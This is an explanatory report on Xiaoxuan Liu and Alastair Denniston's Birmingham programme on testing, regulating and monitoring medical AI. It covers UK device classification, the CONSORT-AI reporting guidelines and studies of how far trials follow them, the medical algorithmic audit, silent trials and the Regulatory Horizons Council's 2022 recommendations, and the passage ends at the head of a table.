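# Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston's regulatory science programme at Birmingham

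## The Birmingham group and the bodies it works with

Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston are doctors with backgrounds in eye medicine who built a research programme at the University of Birmingham on how to test, regulate and monitor medical AI. They work more on checking AI products for health care than on making them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, noted in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that the NHS, the UK's public health service, already uses AI to spot strokes and skin cancers early. A tool that works well in the hospital where it was developed may work less well in another with different scanners and patients. When many hospitals run the same software, one fault can affect many patients.

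The programme works in regulatory science, which studies the methods and evidence that regulators use to judge whether health products are safe and effective. This includes working out what kind of test a regulator should demand of an AI tool that looks for tumours, and on which patients. Running such a test is ordinary clinical research. In an example from outside Birmingham, the MHRA and Brunel University held workshops between October 2021 and March 2022 on AI tools that change after they go on sale because their makers retrain them on new data. They studied how a regulator can know when a tool has changed so much that the original check no longer holds. In *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*, the MHRA describes the result as research and expressly not as a statement of its policy. The Birmingham group's findings likewise bind nobody until a regulator, a journal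 or a hospital adopts them.

### How an AI product reaches an NHS patient

Medical device law applies to software if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. AI software that meets this test is called AI as a medical device (AIaMD). The developer makes the first judgement on whether software qualifies, according to *Determining if a technology is a medical device*, on the AI and Digital Regulations Service's official advice site for developers and NHS staff.

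Whether software counts as a medical device depends more on what its maker claims than on what it does. The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) illustrates this with AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write a summary for the doctor to check. A scribe sold as a help with paperwork is not a medical device, but identical software sold with the claim that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" makes no difference if the sales material implies the opposite. A product can also become a medical device later, when its maker adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, so the MHRA expects companies to reassess it with every change. A scribe can invent a symptom however its maker advertises it, but if it falls outside device law, doctors have to rely on separate NHS England guidance and their hospital's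 own checks.

Software that counts as a device needs a risk class. Class I is low risk, IIa and IIb are medium, and III is high. The maker of a class I device can assess its own product and declare that it meets the rules, which the MHRA's *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification* calls self-certification. From class IIa upwards, an outside organisation called an approved body must examine the device before it goes on sale.

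For diagnostic software, the boundary between class I and class IIa therefore matters most. The MHRA explains in its scribe guidance that software belongs in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". This covers a program that names the disease by itself or supplies decisive information, such as a probability of disease on which the maker expects clinicians to base treatment. Software that no other rule covers falls into class I. If a company reads "decisive" narrowly, it can place its product in class I, and nobody outside the company has to examine the product before doctors start to use it. The MHRA can act on a wrong classification afterwards, and hospital staff can report a device if they think its class is too low.

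According to the NHS Innovation Service's *Regulation*, the MHRA designates the approved bodies, an approved body certifies the device, and the maker then adds the UKCA mark, registers the device with the MHRA and puts it on the market. The European CE mark also remains valid until at least 2028. For most products, the MHRA therefore does its own work before and after certification. It writes guidance, reviews proposals for clinical investigations, collects reports of harm, and can examine a maker's technical file.

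A UKCA mark indicates that a device is safe and performs as its maker intends. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether the NHS should spend money on it, weighing clinical benefit against cost. NICE can also make a faster Early Value Assessment of a promising product and recommend that the NHS use it while evidence accumulates. Where NICE has issued no guidance, hospital staff can apply its evidence standards framework themselves. The framework has 21 standards for mature products and 16 for products whose evidence is still incomplete. Liu and Denniston provided academic leadership for the 2022 framework. The NHS also has a checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which sets minimum requirements in areas such as clinical safety and data protection.

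The hospital makes the final decision. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All adopters' guidance* (July 2026 version) gives the fullest account of what this involves. The safety standard DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess the clinical risks itself and confirm that the developer has met a companion standard. The guidance then recommends local validation, in which staff run the tool on the hospital's own data, check its performance in particular groups of patients, and may try it in silent mode, on live data but with no effect on care. A pilot can follow, with criteria for success or failure set beforehand.

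The AI and Digital Regulations Service marks the risk assessment as a legal requirement and local validation as best practice, "essential" but not compulsory. A hospital must therefore assess the hazards of an AI tool but does not have to measure the tool's accuracy on its own patients. The developer does not have to show the hospital the documents behind the UKCA mark either. This puts a hospital with no specialists in AI evaluation in a weak position, and is one area where research on testing methods could help in practice.

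### Denniston and Liu

Denniston is Professor of Regulatory Science and Innovation at Birmingham and a practising NHS eye consultant. His earlier research was in oculomics, the use of eye imaging and AI to find signs in the retina of present or future disease elsewhere in the body. He coined the term, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Professor Alastair Denniston FMedSci*. He also directed INSIGHT, a data hub for eye health. He was lead author of the Regulatory Horizons Council's 2022 report to government on AI as a medical device, and in September 2025 he became chair of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare.

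Liu qualified in medicine at Birmingham in 2015. For her doctorate there, between 2017 and 2021, she led the clinical validation of an automated technique that detects and measures inflammation inside the eye from optical coherence tomography, a type of cross-sectional scan. This was fair preparation for the later work, which deals with much the same problem of establishing whether doctors can trust a number produced by a machine. She also worked as an NHS eye doctor and as a health scientist at Apple. The University of Birmingham's *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu* lists a 2016 publication she wrote with Denniston about a patient whose heart defect first showed itself as loss of vision. By 2018 they were writing about doctors in the age of AI.

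In 2024 the University of Birmingham described Liu and Denniston as co-leaders of the AI and Digital Health Group, and Liu as an associate professor with a new university fellowship. By then the group had produced SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, its guidelines for reporting clinical trials of AI, and STANDING Together, a project on bias in health data. By 2026 the university listed Liu as an honorary associate professor. Her main post was now at Microsoft AI, as principal scientist and health research lead. She was also a deputy editor of the journal *NEJM AI* and a board member of AI Airlock, the MHRA's scheme for trying out products and rules together. The group had meanwhile taken the name Bright, and in July 2026 its home page, *Responsible innovation in health and care*, named only Denniston as leader. The group's research from the early 2020s is therefore joint work, though Denniston now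 directs the group. Liu's employer develops AI, which is relevant to her more recent statements on regulation.

### The hospital and the research centres

The programme's partner hospital is University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust (UHB), which contributes clinicians. Denniston holds an honorary consultant post there, and Liu was an honorary clinician scientist at the trust in 2024. A hospital also has the scans and records of its own patients, which are needed for local validation.

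UHB also has testing facilities. According to the NIHR HRC-DDR's *HRC DDR Launch Brochure* (2025), the trust hosts one of fourteen HealthTech Research Centres from 2024 to 2029. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which pays for much of the health research done in the NHS, funds all fourteen. Birmingham's covers devices, digital technology and robotics. The Medical Devices Testing and Evaluation Centre works alongside it, helping companies with validation, regulatory compliance and usability studies, in which researchers watch how people handle a product. These facilities serve all kinds of medical technology, so they are evidence that Birmingham could test AI products in a hospital setting, but not of how many it has tested.

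The university and the hospital belong to Birmingham Health Partners, an alliance of local universities, NHS trusts and other health bodies. In 2020 the alliance set up a Centre for Regulatory Science and Innovation under Melanie Calvert, an expert on patient-reported outcomes (what patients say about their health). The centre does research, develops policy and trains people. The alliance's *BHP Centre for Regulatory Science and Innovation* describes a remit much wider than AI, including medicines, trial design and diagnostic tests. Denniston led the centre's AI work until September 2024, when he became director, as the university announced in *Birmingham Health Partners Centre for Regulatory Science and Innovation director appointed*. Liu appears as AI lead after him.

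Another body, the NIHR Incubator for AI and Digital Healthcare, works mainly on training. Denniston won one of the ten incubator awards the NIHR made in 2023, under the original title of Regulatory Science in AI and Digital Healthcare. An NIHR incubator is a virtual network funded to find out what keeps researchers from entering a field and to attract and support new ones. The case for this one was that existing systems for evaluating devices were, in the University of Birmingham's words, "struggling to keep pace" with newer technologies, and that regulators needed a research community to work with.

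The most prominent of the Birmingham bodies is the Centre of Excellence for Regulatory Science and Innovation in AI and Digital Health Technologies (CERSI-AI). It grew out of a government-funded project, which Liu and Denniston led in 2024, to explore a national network on the subject. The centre followed in January 2025, with Denniston as executive director. It is one of seven such centres, and one of two on digital health and AI. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funded the seven together with the MHRA, the Office for Life Sciences and the Medical Research Council. The university gives the Birmingham award as £1 million. The MHRA's *Centres of Excellence for Regulatory Science and Innovation (CERSIs)* (2025) puts the whole programme at £6.2 million, or an average of a little under £900,000 a centre.

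In *New national Centre of Excellence in AI and digital health*, the university speaks of six founding partners but names eight organisations. The count comes to six if one leaves out the University of Birmingham and UHB:

- the University of York
- NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde
- Hardian Health
- Newton's Tree
- Romilly Life Sciences
- the Association of British HealthTech Industries

York handles safety assurance (making and checking the case that a system is safe enough to use), and its researchers bring experience from shipping and aviation, according to the University of York's *CfAA backs safe digital health innovation through new Centre of Excellence* (2025). A University of Glasgow team joined as a delivery partner. It helps start-ups work through the rules and gathers evidence from everyday care for their regulatory submissions, as the University of Glasgow's *DHVL Joins UK’s National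 Centre of Excellence in AI & Digital Health* (2025) explains.

Some of the partners have a commercial stake in what regulators decide. Newton's Tree, for instance, monitors AI systems in NHS hospitals, so a rule requiring more monitoring would presumably bring it work. There is good reason to include such companies, because they know things about AI in daily use that academics do not, but their involvement is also a reason to examine how the centre arrives at its advice. The MHRA helps pay for research into its own methods.

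CERSI-AI's output is harder to establish. The clearest account of its activity is *AI Airlock, CERSIs and a new global AI network for health regulators* (2025), by Marinos Ioannides, the MHRA's head of software and AI medical devices. Ioannides credited the centre with "coordinating key meetings between academics, clinicians and the MHRA" and said that it and a sister centre were already meeting their deliverables, but he named none. He was writing five months after the launch, on behalf of one of the funders. The MHRA page of December 2025 gives CERSI-AI's objective but no outputs. There is more public evidence of the work of the sister centre, RADIANT, which Brunel leads. RADIANT-CERSI's *Regulatory Science Innovator Support Programme 2025-2026* reports that 69 companies took part in its support scheme and offers its training webinars to others. CERSI-AI's meetings with the regulator may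 matter more than webinars, but outsiders cannot check what came of them.

The Birmingham bodies overlap considerably. By September 2025 Denniston led CERSI-AI, the incubator, and a research theme on data and diagnostics at the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, as the University of Birmingham noted when he took the Commission chair. He had also been director of the Birmingham Health Partners centre for a year. The steering group for SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI was already publishing in 2019, before any of these centres existed. A short list of outputs under CERSI-AI's name may therefore mean that the group did little with the grant, or that it published its results under other names.

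It is also unclear how the centre is now funded. The MHRA expected all seven centres to finish in early 2026. Yet in mid-2026 the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Networks* still listed CERSI-AI as active, and in June the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* still described Denniston as the centre's head. The centre therefore seems to have continued beyond its first grant.

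## The group's methods for testing and reporting medical AI

Liu and Denniston's work on methods grew out of a review, *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019). It covered studies that compared health professionals with deep learning, a type of AI that learns patterns from large numbers of examples, in diagnosing disease from medical images. The search covered January 2012 to June 2019 and found 31,587 studies, of which 82 met the criteria. Only 25 of the 82 tested the software on data from outside the sample used to develop it (external validation), and only 14 of those 25 tested the software and the professionals on the same sample.

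In these 14 studies, the software and the professionals were about equally accurate. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly identifies, was 87.0% for the software and 86.4% for the professionals. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, was 92.5% and 90.5% respectively. The margins of error were wide. The reviewers also used the most accurate result from each study, so the figures probably overstate the accuracy of both. Among all the studies with usable numbers, sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100%.

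Those results describe the software of the 2010s. Newer reviews report better results in some fields but still find few direct comparisons with clinicians. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* (2026), which covers tears in the wall of the body's main artery, includes only four studies that compared software with clinicians, with 13 clinicians in total. The software had a sensitivity of 93% against the clinicians' 79%, and a specificity of 89% against 92%. *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning* (2025) based its comparison with experts on three studies.

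Other researchers compare doctors who use AI with doctors who do not, which is closer to how hospitals use most of these products. In the endoscopy studies pooled in *Unassisted Clinicians Versus Deep Learning–Assisted Clinicians in Image-Based Cancer Diagnostics* (2023), sensitivity was 80% without AI and 94% with it, while specificity was 93% without AI and 91% with it.

External validation also remains patchy. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists the published evidence for software that analyses eye images. One product, LumineticsCore, had a randomised trial, validation in several countries and evidence from its use after it went on sale. For another, OphtAI, the reviewers found only retrospective studies, which use existing records, and no external validation.

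### SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI

The 2019 review also found that many studies left out information needed to interpret their accuracy figures, and it called for new reporting standards. Medicine already had two such standards for randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. SPIRIT covers the protocol (the plan researchers write before a trial), and CONSORT covers the report of the results. The Birmingham group and its collaborators wrote an AI extension for each.

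Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) describe how they developed their guidelines in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. In May 2019 they found 316 AI trials in the US trial registry, only seven of which had published results. They drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, the 2019 review and expert advice. They then ran a Delphi survey, which consults experts in rounds and aims to bring them to agreement. Of the 169 experts invited, 103 answered the first round and 91 the second. The experts scored each item's importance from 1 to 9 and proposed 12 more items.

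In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days to discuss and vote on all 41 items. An item needed 80% of the vote to pass. The item on poor-quality data got 77% at first, then 97% after the group reworded it. The final CONSORT-AI has 14 new items, and SPIRIT-AI has 15, according to *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). The working group included people from the MHRA, its US counterpart the FDA, leading medical journals, Google Health and AstraZeneca.

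This process shows that a broad group of experts thought the items important, but it could not show that the items improve trials because so few trials existed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they often had no completed trial to illustrate a decision, and say they wanted to act early. They left out systems that keep learning while in use because they knew of no concrete examples in health care.

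Three of the CONSORT-AI items show what a reader loses when a report is incomplete.

Investigators should state which version of the software they tested, whether earlier studies used the same one, and whether it changed during the trial. Makers often update their software, so without the version a hospital cannot tell whether the trial tested the product now on sale or an earlier one. If the software changed during the trial, the result mixes the performance of two versions.

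**Poor-quality inputs.** Investigators should report how much of the data was missing or unusable and how they handled it. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* (2021) gives the example of a program that looks for arthritis on knee X-rays. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the program rejects the blurred X-rays of 20 out of 100 patients with arthritis and detects the disease in 72 of the other 80. The investigators can report a sensitivity of 90%, although the program found the disease in only 72 of the 100 patients. A reader who does not know about the 20 rejected X-rays cannot judge how the program would do in a clinic with older equipment. Liu and colleagues want the same information about the comparison group, since radiologists also have trouble with blurred scans.

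Investigators should describe any analysis of the software's errors, or explain why they did none. If a program is right 95% of the time, its errors may be spread evenly across patients or fall mostly on one kind of patient, and they may be harmless or fatal. Without an error analysis, readers cannot judge which patients the program is safe for. This reporting item is still fairly lenient, because investigators can satisfy it by giving a good reason for not doing the analysis.

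### How far published trials follow CONSORT-AI

Several teams have checked published trials against the AI items. Among the more recent studies, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) covered all of health care. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) covered general practice and similar settings. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covered trials of AI that produces new content. Nearly all of the trials in this last study tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

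| | Martindale and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 65 trials | 19 trials | 74 reports of 73 trials |
| AI items reported, overall | 86% (median trial) | 65% | 49% |
| Algorithm version | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Poor-quality inputs | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |

The overall figures are not directly comparable, because the teams scored differently. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial. Ko and colleagues left such items out, and gave credit only when a report answered every sub-question they had derived from an item. When they allowed partial credit, the score for poor-quality inputs rose only to 5%. Trials of older kinds of AI have also had trouble with this item. Some endoscopy programs discard unusable images automatically, and Martindale and colleagues found it hard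 to say what investigators should then report.

Liu and Denniston co-authored the 2024 study, and Liu scored the trials herself. Her knowledge of what each item meant was useful, but the guideline's developers were measuring the success of their own work. The later studies, by teams in Beijing and Seoul, had less favourable results.

CONSORT-AI's effect on practice is uncertain. In Martindale and colleagues' sample, the ten trials that reported using it met a median of 96% of all items, old and new, against 84% for trials that mentioned no guideline, but researchers who cite a guideline may be more careful in general. The study did not compare these trials with any from before 2020, and reporting did not improve with later publication dates. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials recommended or required CONSORT-AI. In the newer sample, the nine of 74 reports that cited CONSORT-AI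 met 64% of the AI items that applied to them, against 47% for the others.

### Whether complete reporting makes a device safe

A complete report can describe a bad trial or a dangerous product. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (2026), a review of trials of AI-based digital health products, found that in 64.3% of them both staff and patients knew who was getting the AI, which can make a product look better than it is. Only 28.6% took place at more than one centre. Investigators can disclose that a trial was unblinded and ran at a single centre and still score full marks for complete reporting. Martindale and colleagues did not assess the risk of bias in the trials they reviewed, since they were studying how complete the reports were.

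Liu and colleagues call the checklist items minimum requirements, meant to let readers appraise a trial, and do not claim that the checklist certifies safety. They also say that a plan for monitoring the product after deployment is vital. Their position is reasonable, because readers can only spot a weak trial if the investigators disclose its weaknesses. A regulator or hospital still has to read the report and act on it.

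Ko and colleagues argue that investigators testing chatbots can comply with a CONSORT-AI item without achieving its purpose. A report may name "GPT-4" as the version, but several models have carried that name, and companies update them without notice. Results also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and on settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. CONSORT-AI doesn't require investigators to report either. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases. When the cases included physical examination findings, its leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% of the time at a temperature of 1. The average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to about 26.

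A reader of a chatbot trial may therefore have a completed checklist and still not know which product the investigators tested. Ko and colleagues propose an extension covering the model's components, date of use, means of access, prompt and settings. Liu, Denniston and their co-authors had already suggested in the 2024 study that a future version should address language models, partly because errors are hard to define in settings such as a counselling session.

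### The medical algorithmic audit

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for finding a system's failures in order to judge whether it is safe. They adapted it from a general method for auditing AI by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. Developers can use the procedure, and so can hospital staff, who cannot alter the software but can change how they work with it.

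In an invented example, a hospital audits a program that looks for broken wrists on X-rays. The program gives the right answer for 961 of 1,000 test patients, an accuracy of 96.1%.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors define what the program is for, who will use it and what benefit they expect. They also name the outcomes that must never happen. Here, the program helps emergency staff decide whom to send home, and the worst outcome is that they send home a patient with a broken wrist.

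2. **Mapping.** The auditors follow the patient and the data through the hospital and list what could go wrong. They rank each risk by its severity, its likely frequency and, where useful, the chance that staff will notice the failure in time. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. The ranking only sets priorities, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it as a safety score with a pass mark. In the example, a radiologist points out that some patients have metal plates from earlier operations, which could confuse the program.

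3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors gather documents and data, such as earlier test results and a description of the patients in the training data. Makers rarely share their code, but auditors can learn most of what they need by giving the program new cases and recording its answers. The wrist auditors find no mention of metal plates in the maker's documents, so they mark which of the 1,000 test X-rays show one.

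4. **Testing.** The auditors examine the errors for common features, compare subgroups of patients, and deliberately try to make the program fail, for instance by altering images. In the example, 950 patients have no plate, and the program is wrong about 19 of them, or 2%. It is wrong about 20 of the 50 patients with a plate, or 40%. The overall error rate is the weighted average of the two: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. Only one patient in 20 has a plate, so even a very high error rate in this group barely affects the total. With only 50 patients, the true rate in the group could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, and the auditors should confirm the problem in a larger sample.

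5. **Reflection.** The auditors decide what to do, write a report and plan the next audit. The maker could retrain the program on more X-rays with plates. The hospital could have a radiologist check those X-rays, stop using the program for those patients, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues caution that excluding a group can create a two-tier service in which its members get worse care.

Similar failures occur in practice. The 2022 article draws on an audit of a program that detects hip fractures. The program was wrong in 2.5% of all cases but in 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints. Another program, which looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, scored 0.87 overall on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and 0.77 on the rest. The program had partly learned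 to recognise the treatment, so it did worse on untreated patients, who stood to gain most from a correct diagnosis.

The hip fracture audit shows that the method can uncover a serious weakness. But Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who helped write the method and specialises in such failures, carried out the audit, so it is little evidence that ordinary hospital staff would find the same problem. Liu and colleagues leave open who should do audits, because the work needs both clinical and computing skills, a mix that standard medical courses do not teach. The article also offers no evidence that hospitals which audit their AI harm fewer patients.

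### STANDING Together and the data behind AI

Auditors can compare groups of patients only if someone has recorded which group each patient belongs to. Health datasets often lack this information or include too few people from some groups. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) mention a program for detecting acute kidney injury that did worse for women because its training data contained too few of them. The developers of another program used the past cost of patients' care to measure illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were.

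The STANDING Together project, which Liu and Denniston helped lead, produced two sets of recommendations, 29 in total. Under the first set, people who build datasets should document whom the data describe and what the limitations are, including groups that are missing or poorly recorded. Under the second, people who use datasets to develop or test AI should investigate how the data could bias their product, document their choices, and test how well the product works in different groups, especially those that already have worse health.

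More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 of them took part in the Delphi process. At the final meeting in Birmingham in June 2023, which Denniston chaired, a recommendation needed 70% of the vote. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist. This may discourage box-ticking, but it also makes it harder to measure whether anyone follows them. Better documentation can show a developer that a group is missing from a dataset, but someone still has to collect the missing data.

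### CANAIRI and silent trials

Even a well-documented dataset may differ from the patients a hospital treats today. A silent trial, which runs the AI system on a hospital's live data without affecting care, can reveal such differences. Researchers record the system's output and later compare it with each patient's eventual diagnosis. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, explain that such a trial can also show whether the system works with the hospital's computers, where to set the alert threshold, and whether the system is fair to different groups of local patients.

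Liu co-wrote the article that introduced CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group that is developing guidance on silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the audit and STANDING Together, leads the group. Denniston is not a co-author of the article, so CANAIRI is less of a Birmingham project than the other projects.

A silent trial needs enough patients, staff who understand AI, and a reliable way to establish the right answer. The last requirement can be hard to meet. In *The silent trial* (2022), researchers tested a program that uses ultrasound images to look for blocked kidneys in patients whose kidneys are swollen. They counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery. But surgery also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes, so the program could correctly identify a blocked kidney and still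 be marked wrong.

In a silent trial, clinicians do not act on the AI's output, so the trial cannot show whether they would trust it too much, ignore it, or treat patients better because of it. *AI as an intervention* (2025) therefore recommends using silent trials to choose and check a system before a more expensive randomised trial.

Researchers have paid less attention to silent trials than to building AI or running formal clinical studies, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026), part of the CANAIRI project. The group was still working on its guidance when Adelaide University published *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). In it, McCradden said she would like silent trials, which are optional in the NHS, to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

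## How the research became advice to government, 2020 to 2025

The group's methods reached ministers most visibly through the Regulatory Horizons Council's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (2022). The Council is an independent expert committee that advises the UK government on regulating new technologies. Denniston led the work, with support from Parag Vyas and a team of civil servants, and Liu reviewed a draft.

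The Council seems to have chosen the subject itself. It identified AI in health in 2020 while looking for technologies that might need new rules, and people raised the subject again while the Council was preparing a 2021 report on medical devices in general. After further consultation, the Council narrowed the study to AI that counts as a medical device.

### How the Council gathered its evidence

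The Council asked people what the UK's system lacked, what provisions it needed to make AI devices safe, effective and fair, and what further improvements would give the UK an advantage over other countries. The team also studied the rules in the United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union, and discussed possible solutions with British and foreign regulators.

The acknowledgements list 25 interviewees from bodies such as the MHRA, NICE, NHS England, Google Health and the Wellcome Trust, including two from a patient group. Sixteen organisations, most of them device companies, took part in a workshop with the Association of British HealthTech Industries.

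The Council reported that these people broadly agreed. It published its questions but not the answers, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view, or whether the two patient representatives wanted the same things as the companies. Its evidence was mostly informed opinion about rules. There was hardly any data on harm, and the Council acknowledged that there was "very little evidence" on how safe these products were outside pilot studies.

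### What the Council found missing

The people consulted saw no need for a new regulator and thought existing device law was largely adequate. They wanted guidance on how to apply it to AI, and they wanted the MHRA to have enough staff to write that guidance. The agency's budget had shrunk while Brexit added to its work, and experienced device specialists had left. There were also too few approved bodies to certify products on time.

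Nobody had an overall view of how AI devices performed. The approved bodies saw the makers' test results, but the MHRA asked for them only when it had a specific concern. Once a device was in use, the system depended on individuals noticing and reporting faults. The Council mentioned fears that this amounted to a "voluntary complaints service".

National screening made the problem more urgent. The NHS was already evaluating programs that look for diabetic eye disease and breast cancer. The Council warned that an error in a program used nationally could go unnoticed for months or years, or never be found.

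### The recommendations

The Council made 15 recommendations. Seven of them cover the life of a device from its first tests to its possible withdrawal.

Recommendation 4 says that makers should have to show, before sale, that they have dealt with bias and poor generalisability. A program generalises poorly if it does worse on patients, equipment or hospitals it was not trained on. The Council cited programs that had linked pneumonia to a type of X-ray machine common in intensive care, and skin cancer to the ruler or surgical pen marks in a photograph. The collapsed-lung program that had partly learned to recognise chest drains had the same weakness. For each dataset, makers should state its size, the patients' age, sex and ethnicity, the results for each subgroup, and the software version. This evidence should go into the technical file that the approved body examines, and NICE and hospitals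 should ask for it too.

In Recommendation 6, the Council wanted promising devices to reach patients sooner, with makers gathering more of the evidence afterwards. It proposed a fast route for products the NHS badly needs, a provisional registration from the MHRA, and an "early deployment" route at NICE. It included the condition "where it is safe to do so" in the main text but not in the summary, and the government later replied to the version without it.

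Under recommendation 7, makers should work with each hospital to show that a device is likely to be safe there. They could point to earlier studies in similar places, test the device on the hospital's past records, or run a silent trial.

Recommendation 8 would make active monitoring a condition of using a device. Approved bodies would pass all their performance and safety data to the MHRA, which would store it centrally and could look for patterns across products. Hospitals and manufacturers would examine errors together inside secure NHS computer systems that control access to patient data. The Council warned that buyers overlook the cost of this monitoring, so AI seems better value than it is.

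In Recommendation 9, on updates, the Council supported predetermined change control plans, in which a maker agrees in advance what it may change and how it will check the result. The maker would also name a level of performance at which it must retrain the program. As an invented example, if a program is unsafe when it finds fewer than 85% of cases, the maker might have to retrain it once its detection rate falls to 90%, before patients are in danger.

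Recommendation 10 would require the hospital and the maker to agree in their contract how they will respond to problems, including a "Plan B" in case the hospital has to withdraw the device. A hospital that has reorganised a clinic around a program can't easily switch it off without another way of treating the patients.

Recommendation 12 is for a public register of every AI device on the UK market, with each device's risk class, intended use, and a summary in plain English. The Council also wanted the public to be able to search reports of errors and harm.

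The other eight are broader:

- long-term funding for the MHRA (1) and training for regulators, makers and NHS staff (2)
- a "legislatively light" system that relies mainly on standards and guidance (3)
- information from makers on how far users can understand and question a device's output (5)
- clear guidance for companies new to medical devices (11)
- more involvement of patients and the public (13)
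- UK leadership in aligning rules between countries (14), and use of decisions already made by trusted foreign regulators (15)

### "Safe for all"

On bias, the Council argued that a device should be "safe for all" the patients it is meant for, not just "safe on average". But it did not think regulators should require equal performance in every group.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a program must find at least 85% of cases to be safe. It finds 96% in a group that makes up 90% of patients and 70% in the remaining 10%. The program is safe on average, at 93.4%, but not for the smaller group. If the maker raises the smaller group's figure to 87%, the program is safe for both groups, but it still misses 13 of every 100 cases in the smaller group, compared with 4 in the larger one.

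The Council gave three reasons for allowing such a device onto the market. Exact equality may be impossible, because anyone who divides patients in enough ways will find some difference. Some differences are too small to matter. And if regulators demanded equality, perhaps no device would reach the market and no patient would benefit. The Council still wanted makers to keep narrowing the gaps after approval, and to look at combined groups such as older women from an ethnic minority.

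The reasoning holds for the decision to approve a device, since keeping a safe program from everyone does not help the group it serves less well. It is weaker on what happens after approval. Some of those consulted suggested that the MHRA check whether a device is safe in every group, and that NICE or other bodies judge whether it is fair. But in written evidence to Parliament that same month, the AI and Digital Healthcare Group of University Hospitals Birmingham and the University of Birmingham, which Liu and Denniston led, warned that no single body was accountable for health equity, so it might "fall through the gaps". If so, a program could pass the safety test, help one group much more than another, and widen an existing inequality without any regulator having to act.

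The Council set no general threshold for "safe", which is understandable given how much devices differ. Any threshold would also be hard to test in small groups of patients. If a program makes no errors on 20 patients, its true error rate could still plausibly be around 15%. The Council recognised that uncertainty can itself cause harm, and suggested that where data were scarce, regulators could require makers to collect more after the device was in use. The patients about whom least is known would then be using the device before the maker knew whether it was safe for them.

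### How much of the text came from the research

The Council cited the CONSORT-AI article as a standard for presenting performance data and, less importantly, used the article's definition of AI. It listed STANDING Together among the projects that could help with bias. The clearest link between the research and the advice is the medical algorithmic audit, which recommendation 8 names as a way to monitor devices.

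Elsewhere the text resembles the group's research without citing it. The Council asked for the software's version number, as in CONSORT-AI, and proposed silent trials. Its list of responses to a failing device (retrain it, add a human check, withdraw it) is close to the last step of the audit. Other people could have reached these sensible ideas on their own, and silent trials did not originate in Birmingham.

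Showing that the research changed the advice is much harder, because it requires evidence that the Council would otherwise have recommended something else. The audit came from Denniston's own group, and he led the Council's work, so its appearance there shows that he brought his research with him, not that an independent body weighed the audit against other methods and preferred it. Other proposals had different origins. The Council drew on a US FDA discussion paper for change control plans, and the MHRA was already exploring provisional registration.

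The MHRA's use of the audit would be better evidence, because the agency makes its own decisions. The Birmingham group told Parliament that the MHRA had cited the audit. But the group also said it had worked with the MHRA on the plan for reforming software regulation, so even that citation was not wholly independent.

### The government's reply

The government welcomed the proposals when the Council published them on 30 November 2022, according to Research Professional News' *Independent government advisory committee identifies gaps in regulation of AI and neurotechnology*. A full reply did not come until 10 March 2025, after a change of government. Baroness Merron, a health minister, gave it in a letter published as *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025).

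The government accepted all 15 recommendations, as the trade news site HTN reported, but five of them (1, 7, 9, 10 and 12) only "in principle". Four of those five are among the seven set out in detail above.

| Recommendation | Answer | What the letter offered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
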